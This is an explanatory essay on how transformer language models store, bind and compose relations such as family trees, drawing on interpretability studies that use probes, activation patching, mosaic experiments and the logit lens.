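# How language models process relational reasoning during chain-of-thought generation

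## Relations, written reasoning and what can change inside a model

Relational reasoning means working out how things are related from relations already given. People do it when they decide which of three friends is the oldest, or who is whose cousin. Large language models can do it too, and on some problems they do much better if they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write long chains of thought, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards desired outputs. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models reason in several steps, reports that the gains are mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic, and are often negligible on questions that only test knowledge. It is harder to determine how the steps change the model's internal workings than whether they help.

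### A family of three

A small puzzle is enough to define the terms: "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol. Who is Carol's grandmother?" A model that writes out its steps might continue: "Carol's mother is Beth. Beth's mother is Alice. So the grandmother is Alice." The family comes from *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026), which tested how eleven openly available models store statements like "Alice has daughter Beth."

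Alice, Beth and Carol are entities, and a relation is a stated link between two of them, here "has daughter". Beth also has a role, the middle generation of three, which would be the same if her name were Eve. The model must internally link the name "Beth" to that role, and this link is called a binding. Composition combines relations into a new one: the mother of a mother is a grandmother. Each relation used to get from the question to the answer is a hop, so the puzzle takes two hops. Beth is its bridge entity because the route from Carol to Alice goes through her, but the question doesn't name her. Even the first written step must reverse a relation rather than just copy it, because the prompt gives the link from mother to daughter and the solution needs the link from daughter to mother.

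Alice is the first name in the prompt, so a model that always answered with the first name would solve the puzzle without working out any family relations. Experimenters guard against this by varying the names and the order of the sentences. The precaution matters because order can affect results. Pan and colleagues describe a study of arithmetic without written steps in which performance collapsed when the premises came in random order.

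### How a transformer generates text

Essentially all large language models in use are transformers, a type of neural network. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) sets out the design formally. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects both the token and its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. If "Beth" is a single token, a model with 40 layers computes 40 hidden states for "Beth" in the first sentence and another 40 for "Beth" in the second.

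Every layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other positions, and a feed-forward part, which reworks each position by itself. For each position i, a head computes a query vector q(i), a key vector k(i) and a value vector v(i). It compares the query at position i with the key at position j:

score(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

where d is the length of the key vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and position i receives the weighted sum of the values. If a head puts a weight of 0.9 on the second "Beth" and 0.1 on "Alice", it passes on 0.9 times Beth's value plus 0.1 times Alice's. Keys thus settle where a head reads, and values settle what it gets from there.

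In models that generate text, each position can read only from itself and earlier positions, a restriction Kolaitis and Sengupta call future masking. The model uses the top hidden state at the last position to choose the next token, appends that token to the text, and runs again on the longer text.

Masking has a consequence that governs everything else about written reasoning. The hidden states at the first "Beth" depend on "Alice has daughter Beth" and on nothing that comes afterwards: not the second sentence, not the question, and not any step the model writes later. They stay fixed once the model has computed them. In practice, software saves the keys and values of earlier tokens so that later tokens can read them without the model redoing the work, and this saved record is the key-value memory. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, point out that it holds nothing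 the model could not recompute, identically, from the text itself. So no amount of writing revises the model's encoding of the prompt. If a representation of Beth "changes during reasoning", the changed version belongs to a later token. (A prompt that puts the question first would give different states at "Beth", but that is a different prompt, and its states are just as fixed.)

### What a written token adds

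Each token passes through the layers once, and the number of layers is the same for easy and hard tokens. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated upper bounds on the longest chain of elementary operations between one token and the next in Google's Gemma 3 models. At maximum text length, the bound is 4,490 for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. Longer texts barely raise such numbers. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) give a formula for a standard transformer in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, by which doubling the text length adds one operation per layer to the dozens already required.

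Within one forward pass, information moves up through the layers and from earlier positions to later ones, but never back down the layers. Suppose that only attention heads in layer 20 of 40 can find someone's mother, and that the model doesn't identify Beth as Carol's mother until layer 25. The heads in layer 20 have already run at that position, so they can't make the second hop, from Beth to her mother. Some evidence suggests that this happens. Pan and colleagues describe experiments by Biran and others on two-hop questions, in which many failures came from a late first hop and feeding a later state back into an earlier layer could correct them.

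Writing out the intermediate answer avoids this problem. Once the model has produced the word "Beth", that word enters layer 1 at a new position, and by layer 20 the heads can look up Beth's mother. Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that the chain of thought is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones in a transformer. The new token also has its own hidden states, keys and values, where the model can store results that later tokens can attend to.

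A model can get one of these benefits without the other. Pan and colleagues cite work in which models solved hard problems after producing rows of dots in place of meaningful steps, and they take this as a sign that extra tokens supply computational depth. That seems to overstate what the dots provide, because a dot that is the same whatever the model has computed cannot carry Beth from layer 25 back to layer 1. The dots give the model more positions at which to work in parallel, which is useful but does not lengthen the sequence of dependent steps.

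The theory is clearer for steps with content. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer's depth limits the number of serial computations it can do without written steps, and that T steps can raise this number to T. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect sharper results. With realistic numerical precision and no written steps, a transformer can recognise only languages in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of constant depth can handle. The same limit holds if the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the input's length. If the number grows polynomially, an idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Most theorists believe that this class is much larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

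None of this shows that the grandmother puzzle needs written steps. The theorems concern problems that keep growing, whereas two hops fit within a few dozen layers, and Qin and colleagues found that models above roughly ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) could answer such questions directly. The theorems also concern what some setting of the parameters could do, and *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) explicitly cautions that a model may never learn to use its intermediate steps well.

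Levy and colleagues compare chain-of-thought generation to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval the person can read the board and add one word. The board has to hold enough for the person to continue, but it need not record the calculations made in between, and the words need not mean the same thing to the writer as to a visitor. "Carol's mother is Beth" could be a result that later tokens depend on, or it could be unnecessary if the model had already arrived at Alice before it wrote anything.

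The analogy leaves out the model's hidden states. The choice of each word carries little information, but the hidden states behind it are vectors with thousands of numbers, and attention at the next layer up makes these available to later tokens. Although the text completely determines these states, a person reading it does not see them.

Some newer designs loosen the limit on depth. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times for one token. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a model that feeds the previous token's top hidden state back into the bottom layer along with the token itself, so the token is no longer the only information passed back. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, covered reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses some design of this kind. Sheffield and colleagues quote a reply from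 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Outsiders cannot check that, so it is safest to assume one fixed pass through the layers per token only for models whose design is public.

### What could change while the model writes

With the prompt's states fixed, a claim that reasoning alters the model's representation of the family can mean at least three things.

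New hidden states may encode relations that the prompt never stated. For example, the state at the full stop after "Carol's mother is Beth" may encode that relation for later use. A few tokens later, another state may encode Alice as the grandmother before the word "grandmother" appears in the solution. On this account, the model adds derived facts without changing the original ones.

Or the model may encode a later mention of a word differently. "Beth" occurs four times, twice in the prompt and twice in the solution. At the first mention, nothing in the text has shown that Beth has a child, so the hidden states there cannot mark her as the middle generation based on the text, whereas the states at the fourth mention can. But a difference between the two is weak evidence that the model has encoded her place in the family, because any word gets different states after different preceding text.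 The comparison needs a control, such as an equally long continuation about the weather that also ends in "Beth".

Alternatively, where the attention heads read may matter more than what information is stored. Just before the model writes "Beth", the useful information is in the prompt's second sentence. Just before it first writes "Alice", the useful information is in the prompt's first sentence, and for the final "Alice" a head could copy from the solution's second sentence. The family tree might stay unchanged in the key-value memory throughout while the heads read from different positions.

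The three can occur together, but evidence for one is not evidence for another. For example, a model can show a new pattern of attention while still encoding every name in the ordinary way. Qin and colleagues suggest that models may "dynamically refine and restructure the cognitive map" as they write, which would cover at least the first two. This is a conjecture, because the models in their experiments answered without writing steps.

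### Probes, patching, ablation and steering

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states. To test for roles, a researcher might run the model on 1,000 puzzles with different names, collect the hidden states at each name, and train the probe on 800 of the puzzles to tell grandmother, mother and daughter apart. If the probe then labels 95% of the names in the other 200 puzzles correctly, compared with 33% by guessing, the states contain information about roles that the probe can extract.

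A probe may recover a relation from hidden states even if the model doesn't use it. In the running example, the probe might recover the entire family tree while the model answers with the first name in the prompt. Attention mixes a great deal of context into every hidden state, and much of it may have no bearing on the next word. A powerful probe could also learn to combine "Carol's mother is Beth" and "Beth's mother is Alice" itself, leading the researcher to attribute that composition to the model. Small probes and unfamiliar names reduce this second risk, but the probe may still recover information the model doesn't use. For this reason, Pan and colleagues write that correlational analysis "only proves information presence" and call for interventions.

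Activation patching is the most common intervention. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The clean run uses the original puzzle, whose answer is Alice. The corrupted run uses a near copy, say with "Diana" in place of "Alice", whose answer is Diana. The patched run uses the corrupted puzzle again, except that the researcher overwrites one internal state with its counterpart from the clean run. Let D be the model's raw score for "Alice" minus its raw score for "Diana". Then

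effect = (D(patched) − D(corrupted)) / (D(clean) − D(corrupted))

In a hypothetical example, if D is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the effect is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75, so the patch restored three quarters of the gap. An effect of 0 means the patch did not change D, and 1 means it restored the whole gap. Values can also fall outside this range. For example, a patched D of 5 would give 1.125. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) reports that a similar score can also fall outside the range.

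Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of a patch determines what it tests. Copying a clean state into a corrupted run tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying a corrupted state into a clean run tests whether it is necessary. If two components each supply one hop and the answer needs both, restoring only one won't restore the answer, but corrupting either one will break it. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one will restore the answer, and corrupting only one won't break it. Written reasoning is likely to produce this second case. By the time the model writes its final "Alice", the name appears in both the prompt and the solution, so corrupting one copy may leave the answer intact even if the model normally reads from that copy.

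A patch also reveals only what differs between the two prompts. Exchanging Alice for Diana traces a name, so to trace the relation, a researcher would keep the names and change "grandmother" to "mother" in the question, which moves the answer from Alice to Beth. The way the researcher corrupts the prompt also affects the results. When Zhang and Nanda searched for the layers in which the older model GPT-2 XL recalls facts, adding random noise to the key words gave peak effects two to five times as high as swapping those words for similar ones. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states it would never normally reach, and they recommend swapping words instead.

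When a model writes out its steps, a patch early in the solution may change a word and, with it, all the text that follows. Experimenters therefore have to choose whether to hold the text fixed. Doing so isolates what the patched state contributes through internal channels, whereas letting the model write freely measures the total effect, including any that passes through the words. The two effects can differ sharply, so a result means little unless the reader knows which one was measured. Mosaic experiments extend patching by recombining internal records from several prompts, and attribution graphs map estimated influences from input tokens through internal features to an output token.

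Ablation removes or neutralises a component to see what fails. A crude way to do this is to set the component's output to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to replace the output with its average over many prompts, since zero has no special meaning for the model. *reward-lens* (2026), which documents a software library for such tests, warns that zeroing in particular can produce abnormal internal states. If the model can no longer name the grandmother after a head is removed, that head mattered to some part of the task, but that part may have been grammar or recognising names rather than the family relation. If nothing fails, another component may have compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of what the removed one had contributed.

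Steering means adding a chosen vector to a hidden state, or mixing one in, and recording how the model's behaviour changes. Qin and colleagues built such a vector by subtracting the states of one name in two different roles, which should cancel the name and leave the difference between the roles. When they added it to one person's states and subtracted it from another's in a new family, the models mostly answered as though the two people had swapped roles. This is good evidence that the vector represents the difference between the roles. However, a vector can influence a model that does not normally use that direction, and a large enough change in almost any direction will disrupt the output. A specific wrong answer is therefore more informative than a broken one. If an edit meant to swap Alice and Beth makes the model name Beth as the grandmother, the edit has probably changed how the model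 represents the family structure, whereas almost any kind of damage could lower the score for "Alice".

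## How a family tree stated in a prompt is stored and searched

The most detailed evidence on how a model stores relations it has just read comes from Qin and colleagues. They gave each model two statements linking three entities, asked a question about them, and told it to output exactly one word. They also switched off the Qwen3 models' thinking mode. The results are therefore a baseline, because the model has to do all its processing of the family before the first word of its answer.

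The eleven models ranged from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. The fourteen settings were of four types: family trees, orderings (who is older than whom), signed interactions (one gene activates or represses another) and equivalence (x equals y, y does not equal z). The larger models answered reliably in most settings, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so they weren't relying on anything they had learned about particular names.

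In a mosaic experiment, the researchers first run the model on two or more prompts and record its hidden states over the relationship statements. These states form a grid with one row for each token, from "Alice" to the last full stop, and one column for each layer. The researchers then assemble a new grid from parts of the recorded ones, replace the model's own states with it, and let the model process a question normally. While processing the question, the model can access the statements only through the keys and values it computes from this grid, so its answer depends on which family the grid describes. Because the model does the decoding, any information it recovers is information it can use, whereas a probe may recover information the model can't use. However, a model that is bad at the task will also decode the grid poorly. Qin and colleagues got some odd, hard-to-interpret results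 in settings where a model struggled even with an ordinary prompt.

### Exchanging Beth for Eve

After reading "Alice has daughter Beth", a model could store the relation as a property of one person, by adding something like "has mother Alice" to the states at "Beth". Qin and colleagues call this attribute tagging. Because of future masking, only "Beth", the later name, could carry the tag. Earlier studies had found that models recall facts from training in a similar way, by adding attributes to the states at a name. Alternatively, the model could keep an abstract structure, a mother and a daughter without names, and bind the names to it.

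To decide between the two, the researchers recorded a second family, "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona", and copied the row at the first "Eve" over the row at the first "Beth". If the row carries a tag, "has mother Daisy", the model should name Daisy as Eve's mother. If the row carries a name bound to a place in a structure, Eve has taken Beth's place and the model should name Alice. The models answered Alice, and in Gemma 3 27B, which supplies most of the detailed results, the probability of Daisy barely increased.

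The researchers had not expected the other answers. The second "Beth" remained, so the mosaic corresponded to the text "Alice has daughter Eve. Beth has daughter Carol", which leaves Eve without a child. Yet the models answered that Eve's daughter was Carol and that Carol was Alice's granddaughter. When asked who Alice's daughter was, Gemma split its probability between Beth and Eve.

Qin and colleagues conclude from these answers that the states describe a single structure with three places. Two separate mother-daughter pairs, linked only by the name "Beth", could not produce the answers, because the exchange had broken that link. The researchers call the places symbols and draw them as a triangle, a square and a circle. Alice is bound to the triangle, both mentions of Beth to the square, and Carol to the circle. Eve takes over the square, so the daughter in the second sentence becomes hers.

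Masking also limits what the square can mean. The row at the first "Eve" cannot contain "middle generation" or "mother of Fiona", and can at most mark her as the daughter in the first statement or as the second person mentioned. The link to Carol must come from the second sentence, where the states at the repeated "Beth" carry the same mark. A person's full role in the family is therefore spread over several rows.

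The mark might also be just a position in the text, such as "the name at token 131". Qin and colleagues tried to scramble such position codes in two ways. They exchanged the finished rows of Alice and Beth, which swaps the positional signals that these models apply when they compute keys. They also put blank tokens before the statements to record "Alice" at the position where "Beth" normally stands, and vice versa. If models looked up relations by token position, either change should have made Gemma name Beth as Alice's mother. Neither had much effect on Gemma's answers.

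### Names and roles as a sum

The simplest way for a row to combine a name with a role is to add two vectors. For a name n and a symbol s, the proposal is

a(n, s) ≈ φ_name(n) + φ_sym(s)

where a(n, s) is the row at the name, φ_name(n) depends only on the name, and φ_sym(s) depends only on the symbol. One alternative is a conjunctive code, in which each pairing has its own pattern, so that knowing the vector for "Alice as grandmother" would not help to predict the one for "Daisy as grandmother".

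An example in two dimensions shows how to tell them apart. Let the name vectors be (4, 1) for Alice, (1, 3) for Carol and (2, 5) for Daisy. Let the grandmother's place add (1, 0) and the granddaughter's place add (0, 2). Daisy's row is then (3, 5) as grandmother and (2, 7) as granddaughter. Subtracting the two gives the role-swap vector

δ = (2, 7) − (3, 5) = (−1, 2)

in which Daisy's name has cancelled out. Alice as grandmother has the row (5, 1). Adding δ gives (4, 3), which is exactly her row as granddaughter, (4, 1) + (0, 2). Carol as granddaughter has the row (1, 5), and subtracting δ gives (2, 3), her row as grandmother. If the code were conjunctive, the difference between Daisy's two rows would be useless for Alice, and the edit would produce a vector that matched nobody in any role.

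Qin and colleagues used a δ of this kind to swap the roles by steering. They applied it at every layer to a family that did not include Daisy, and it worked in most settings.

The exceptions all involved orderings, such as which place is east or north of another. Qin and colleagues suspect that the tokens after each name hold copies of its role, and that these copies conflict with the edited row because the edit doesn't change them. This explanation is plausible but untested. The two equivalence settings provide no evidence either way, because if x equals y and y equals z, exchanging x and z changes nothing.

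### Composing relations while reading or when asked

To answer the grandmother question, the model must join two links. It could join them while reading, so that by "Carol" its states already place her two generations below Alice, much as an animal keeps track of its location by adding up its own movements. Or it could store the links separately, like the edges of a graph, and join them only when a question requires it. Qin and colleagues call the first prospective composition and the second retrospective composition.

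The test changes only the first relation. In the control prompt, Alice has daughter Beth and Beth has daughter Carol. In the donor prompt, Alice has *mother* Beth and Beth has daughter Carol, which makes Carol Alice's sister. The mosaic uses the donor's rows from the second relation through "Carol" and the control's rows everywhere else. The transplanted rows cover the same words in both prompts, so they can differ only because of the earlier text. If the model composes the relations while reading, these rows should carry the information that Carol is Alice's sister. If it composes them when asked, the rows hold only the link from Beth to Carol, and the model should still treat Carol as Alice's granddaughter.

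Across models and settings, the answers generally matched the control prompt, so Carol remained the granddaughter. This is good evidence that models mostly compose when asked. Family trees are the easiest setting in which to explain the result, but they also produced the clearest exceptions.

Gemma 3 27B gave the expected answers in the arrangement above, but not when the researchers swapped the two prompts, taking Carol's rows from the three-generation family and the rest from the family with two sisters. The answers to two of the four reported questions followed the two-hop relation in the donor prompt. The answer to a third, asked of the same mosaic, followed the control. The fourth question was about the direct link between Beth and Carol, and the model's answer was disrupted even though that link is the same in both prompts. Llama 3.1 70B deviated from the expected answers even in the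 original arrangement.

Carol's rows may contain a copy of the first link, which the model sometimes uses instead of the original. This would explain the two-hop answers but not the damage to the direct link. Composition while reading explains both. If the model works out a location for Carol from everything before her, her location relative to Alice comes from the donor and no longer fits Beth's location, which comes from the control.

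A plot of the hidden states of Llama 3.1 70B supports the same conclusion. At the second relation word, the states depended on both relations, while at "Carol" they seemed to depend mainly on the more recent one. The plot is weaker evidence than the mosaics because it is correlational and shows only two dimensions. Together, the plot and the mosaics suggest that the model stores the family in two forms, as separate links and as a partly composed whole. Qin and colleagues do not know what determines which form the model uses for a given question.

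They also saw occasional shifts toward the donor's answer in orderings. These are harder to interpret because the right answer in some of the mosaics is "Unknown", and the models often failed to give that answer even with an ordinary prompt. For example, if Alice is taller than Beth and Beth is shorter than Carol, we can't tell whether Alice is taller than Carol.

The claim that the model combines family links when asked a question is about timing, so it doesn't settle whether the model joins the links layer by layer. Two-hop questions have too few links to test this.

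### Looking up a role from a name and a name from a role

To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model that stores families in this way must look up the square from the name "Beth", follow the link to the triangle, and look up the name "Alice" from the triangle. Since keys guide where a head reads and values supply what it gets, the lookup from name to symbol should need information about names in the keys but not in the values. The lookup from symbol to name should need it in the values but not in the keys, and should happen at later layers.

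Qin and colleagues tested this by erasing names from the key-value memory. They replaced selected keys or values with their averages over 100 sets of names, which preserves the relations but obscures who the people are. In their "keys-first" memory, names remain only in the keys of the lower layers and the values of the upper layers. The "values-first" memory has the opposite arrangement. If the account is right, the model should answer correctly only with the keys-first memory, whereas a model that needed names in both keys and values throughout should fail with either. Performance held up only with the keys-first memory. This evidence is slightly weaker for the Qwen models, because the researchers moved the boundary between lower and upper layers to two thirds of the way up after performance dropped with it at the middle layer.

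The researchers then erased names from more and more of the keys-first memory, each time choosing the keys or values whose loss they estimated would do the least harm. Gemma's performance began to fall significantly only when about 200 keys and values, roughly 1% of the total, still contained names. These were scattered across many layers. Other keys and values can also support correct answers, since at some stages the erased part could do so when the researchers tested it separately.

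Finally, the researchers replaced the values that lead from the triangle to the name "Alice" with the corresponding values from Daisy's family. If the model keeps a single record of the relation between Alice and Beth, this edit should change the answers in both directions or in neither. If the two lookups use separate keys and values, it should change the model's answer only when the correct answer is Alice.

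The result was one-directional. The model still answered "Beth" to "Who is Alice's daughter?" but answered "Daisy" to "Who is Beth's mother?" No family tree fits both answers. This is perhaps the study's most convincing result, because general damage would be unlikely to produce one particular wrong name in the predicted direction while leaving the answer to the reverse question unchanged.

The effect depends on the form of the question. A model can answer "Is Beth's mother Alice?" by comparing symbols, without retrieving a name. Gemma still answered yes-or-no questions well when names were removed from all the values. The smallest working set the researchers report for these questions contained names in 143 keys but only 16 values. Editing keys also changed the answers in both directions, so that Gemma answered yes to both "Is Beth's mother Daisy?" and "Is Daisy's daughter Beth?" In a few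 of the other settings, edits gave unexpected answers. Qin and colleagues again suspect redundant copies, this time outside the set they edited.

### Symbols in patterns of arbitrary words

Models also form symbols of this sort in simpler tasks. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B patterns of randomly chosen words. For example, "cat dog cat" and "sun pen sun" follow the rule ABA, so "cup key" should be followed by "cup". Under the rule ABB, it would be followed by "key". After two examples, the model completed 95% of the patterns correctly, also without written steps.

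Yang and colleagues trace the answer to three types of attention head:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the words within an example and mark the last one as an A or a B.
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, use the marked examples to predict which symbol comes next.
- Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the word that goes with the predicted symbol.

To separate symbols from words, they patched between prompts whose examples end in the same word but in different roles, such as "cat dog cat" and "dog cat cat". Since the last word is the same, any effect from patching there has to come from its role. When they removed the heads with the largest effects, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero, whereas removing control heads from the same layers did this only once almost every head was gone.

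This is much like the procedure that Qin and colleagues propose, which goes from name to symbol, from symbol to symbol, and back to a name. The middle step differs because the model has to follow relations stated in the prompt in the family puzzle, whereas in the word patterns it has to infer a rule from examples, and the only relation involved is whether two words are the same. Qin and colleagues did not try to identify individual heads, so it is unknown whether the same heads are used in both tasks. The symbols are also not perfectly abstract, since Yang and colleagues found traces of the particular words in the outputs of both the symbol abstraction heads and the symbolic induction heads.

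Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on similar patterns to find out what makes them develop symbols. Their main measure, the flip rate, is how often the network switches to the answer the other rule requires when they subtract the average vector for role A at the end of the example and add the average vector for role B. As with the role-swap vector, this works only if a role contributes roughly the same vector regardless of the word.

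The flip rate rose from near zero with 200 training examples to 100% with 100,000, but this comparison doesn't prove much because the networks with 200 examples couldn't do the task on new prompts. A better comparison varied how strongly each word predicted its role. All of these networks were nearly perfect on prompts like those they had trained on, yet the flip rate fell from 98% when every word could play either role to almost zero when each word always played the same one. In a second task, linking entities to attributes, the same change lowered the flip rate less, from 100% to 44%. Names in ordinary text are closer to the condition that favours symbols, since an Alice can be a mother in one story and a daughter in another.

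Architecture mattered much less. A network without any attention also reached a flip rate of 100%. Qin and colleagues list the key-value structure of attention among the ingredients that may be enough to produce symbols, but it seems unnecessary on these small tasks.

Li and Webb trained transformers that developed symbol abstraction heads but no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. The models applied the rule by rotating the vectors that held the two candidate words, so that the correct one ended up where the output layer could read it. Networks with similar symbols can therefore compute with them differently, so finding symbols in a model is weak evidence about how it uses them to reach an answer.

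### Token position and order of mention

The finding that token positions matter little seems to clash with a common view, that models retrieve bound entities by their position. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this view with lists of up to 20 statements, such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam". They ran two such tasks on nine models and a further eight on two of them. They distinguish three ways of finding what Ann loves:

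- With the positional mechanism, the model works out that Ann is in the first statement and takes the item from there.
- With the lexical mechanism, it looks for the item bound to the name "Ann".
- With the reflexive mechanism, it follows a pointer that leads directly to "ale".

The reflexive mechanism helps the model answer the reverse question, "Who loves ale?" Because of masking, the states at "Ann" cannot contain anything about ale, which comes later. So while reading, the model attaches a pointer to "Ann" at the word "ale", where it can find it when the question comes.

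The experiment is set up so that each mechanism predicts a different answer. In the first prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copy the hidden state at the last token of the second prompt into the first, just before the layer at which the model retrieves the answer. If this state encodes "second statement", the output should be jam. If it encodes "whatever goes with Ann", the output should be ale, and if it is a pointer to pie, the output should be pie.

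In Gemma 2 2B with 20 statements, position dominated at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from statements close to the one in the indicated position, as if the model knew only roughly where to look. The other two mechanisms did much of the work there. Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise the mixture in a formula for the score of the item in statement i:

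score(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the statements that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ varies with the place in the list. Each bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The researchers fitted the three weights w to the model's behaviour, and the lexical and reflexive weights also vary with the place in the list. The formula's predictions scored about 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical distributions. A purely positional account scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 for giving every item the same probability.

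The results differ from those for the family puzzle partly because the tasks differ. In these lists, no entity occurs in two statements, and a question never requires more than one statement. But Beth is in both statements about her family, so looking for "the statement with Beth" doesn't identify which one to read. The grandmother question also starts from a name in the second statement and ends with a name in the first. List length doesn't explain the difference. Position works best in short lists, and studies with two or three statements had explained the answers by position alone, so position should have mattered a great deal with the two statements Qin and colleagues used.

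A better explanation is that "position" refers to different things in the two studies. Qin and colleagues scrambled token positions, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied order, such as whether a person appears in the second statement, wherever that statement falls in the text. The scrambling left order intact. Alice is still the first person mentioned when blank tokens precede the statements, and any label such as "first person" moved with its row when the researchers exchanged finished rows.

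The other mosaics are also consistent with labels for order. Eve was the second person in her family, as Beth was in hers, and Daisy's two rows came from the first and last places. The triangle, square and circle may therefore stand for the first, second and third person mentioned, with the family relations stored as links between these labels. If so, the two studies' findings are largely consistent. One could check this by taking δ from families listed from oldest to youngest and applying it to a family listed from youngest to oldest. If the labels stand for order, δ would still swap the first and last person. If they stand for generations, it would push the granddaughter further towards a role she already has.

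*Mixing Mechanisms* also reveals a gap in the case against attribute tagging. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that when a pointer leads to an entity missing from the prompt, it has no effect and the model relies on position alone. Daisy was missing from the mosaic in the Eve experiment, so if Eve's row contained a pointer to Daisy rather than a full record of her name, the model could have fallen back on Alice. Repeating the experiment with a donor family whose mother also appears in the control prompt would close this gap.

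### What written steps could change

Qin and colleagues offer two untested ideas about why written steps help. The steps may give the model more computation to join the stored links, and they may add to the map of the family while the model is still searching it.

After the model writes "Beth's mother is Alice. So the grandmother is Alice", for instance, it might have a direct link between Carol and Alice, so a later question about the two of them would take one hop instead of two. It might bind the new mention of "Beth" to the same square as the old ones, or set up new symbols for the people in its solution. It might also do none of this and simply copy names from the sentences it has written. Telling these possibilities apart would take a mosaic experiment on the written steps, because the states in every mosaic so far came from the two statements in the prompt.

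## Answering long chains of relations at once or in written steps

Testing a model on chains longer than the one in the three-person family can show whether it combines relations one after another across its layers. If each hop takes some layers, a model that answers immediately should use more of them on longer chains and eventually run out.

### Family stories with up to ten hops

In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) ran this test on five families of pretrained models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters. Their stories come from CLUTRR, a generator that Sinha and others released in 2019. A three-hop story could read: "Alice has a daughter called Beth. Beth has a daughter called Carol. Carol has a brother named Dan. Therefore, Dan is Alice's". The next word should be "grandson". All fourteen possible answers are single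 tokens, so the model has to answer in one forward pass, without writing any steps.

A model can join the relations in a chain in different orders. It could work out that Carol is Alice's granddaughter and then add Dan, or work out that Dan is Beth's son and then add Alice. With eight relations, it could join neighbouring pairs to leave four, then two, then one, which takes three rounds instead of the seven needed from left to right. Depth could therefore grow much more slowly than the number of hops, even if the model actually composes the relations.

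To see when the answer forms, Curth and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer early to turn a middle layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token:

p(l) = softmax(W · norm(h(l)))

Here h(l) is the hidden state at the last position after layer l, norm rescales it, and W converts the rescaled state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These are the scores the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. A hidden state can hold the answer in a form that the output layer can't yet decode, so the answer may form before the logit lens detects it.

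In every model, family words became highly probable about two thirds of the way through the layers. In some of the larger models, including Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier on short stories than on long ones. In most of the smaller models, it rose at the same layer for every length, but these models were poor at the task. Accuracy sometimes fell in the final layers. A version of Phi-4 trained for reasoning reached up to 50% on ten-hop stories in its middle layers but only 10% at the end, where its top choice was often a blank to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect that the prompt format did not suit the model.

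They also traced individual relations by patching. Suppose Ed has a brother Finn, Finn has a brother Gus, and Gus has a brother Hal, so Hal is Ed's brother. If the middle "brother" is changed to "father", Hal becomes Ed's uncle. They ran the changed story and replaced one hidden state with the corresponding state from the original. If replacing the state at the changed word brings back the answer "brother", the model still has to read the relation from that word. The relation has already reached the last position if replacing the state there brings back "brother".

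In longer stories, information about each relation generally began to leave its own position at earlier layers. It also reached the last position earlier in stories that started with only brothers and sisters, but not in stories with more varied relations. The more reliable finding is therefore that models start combining relations earlier when the chain is longer. These experiments used at most 30 stories per setting. They also included wrong answers as long as the change altered them, so they show where a relation influences the answer, but not whether the model composes it correctly.

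### Training a model on the stories

The researchers then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories in which labels such as "Person1" replaced names. They used both full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, and LoRA, which trains a small add-on, in this case only for the attention parts of the model.

Full fine-tuning and LoRA both taught the models to solve new stories of the lengths they were trained on. After full fine-tuning, the answers to longer stories became readable at later layers, which is the clearest sign in the study that the models use more layers for chains with more hops. After LoRA, the answers became readable at about the same layer for stories of all lengths, although patching showed that these models also spread the mixing of relations over more layers when the chain was longer.

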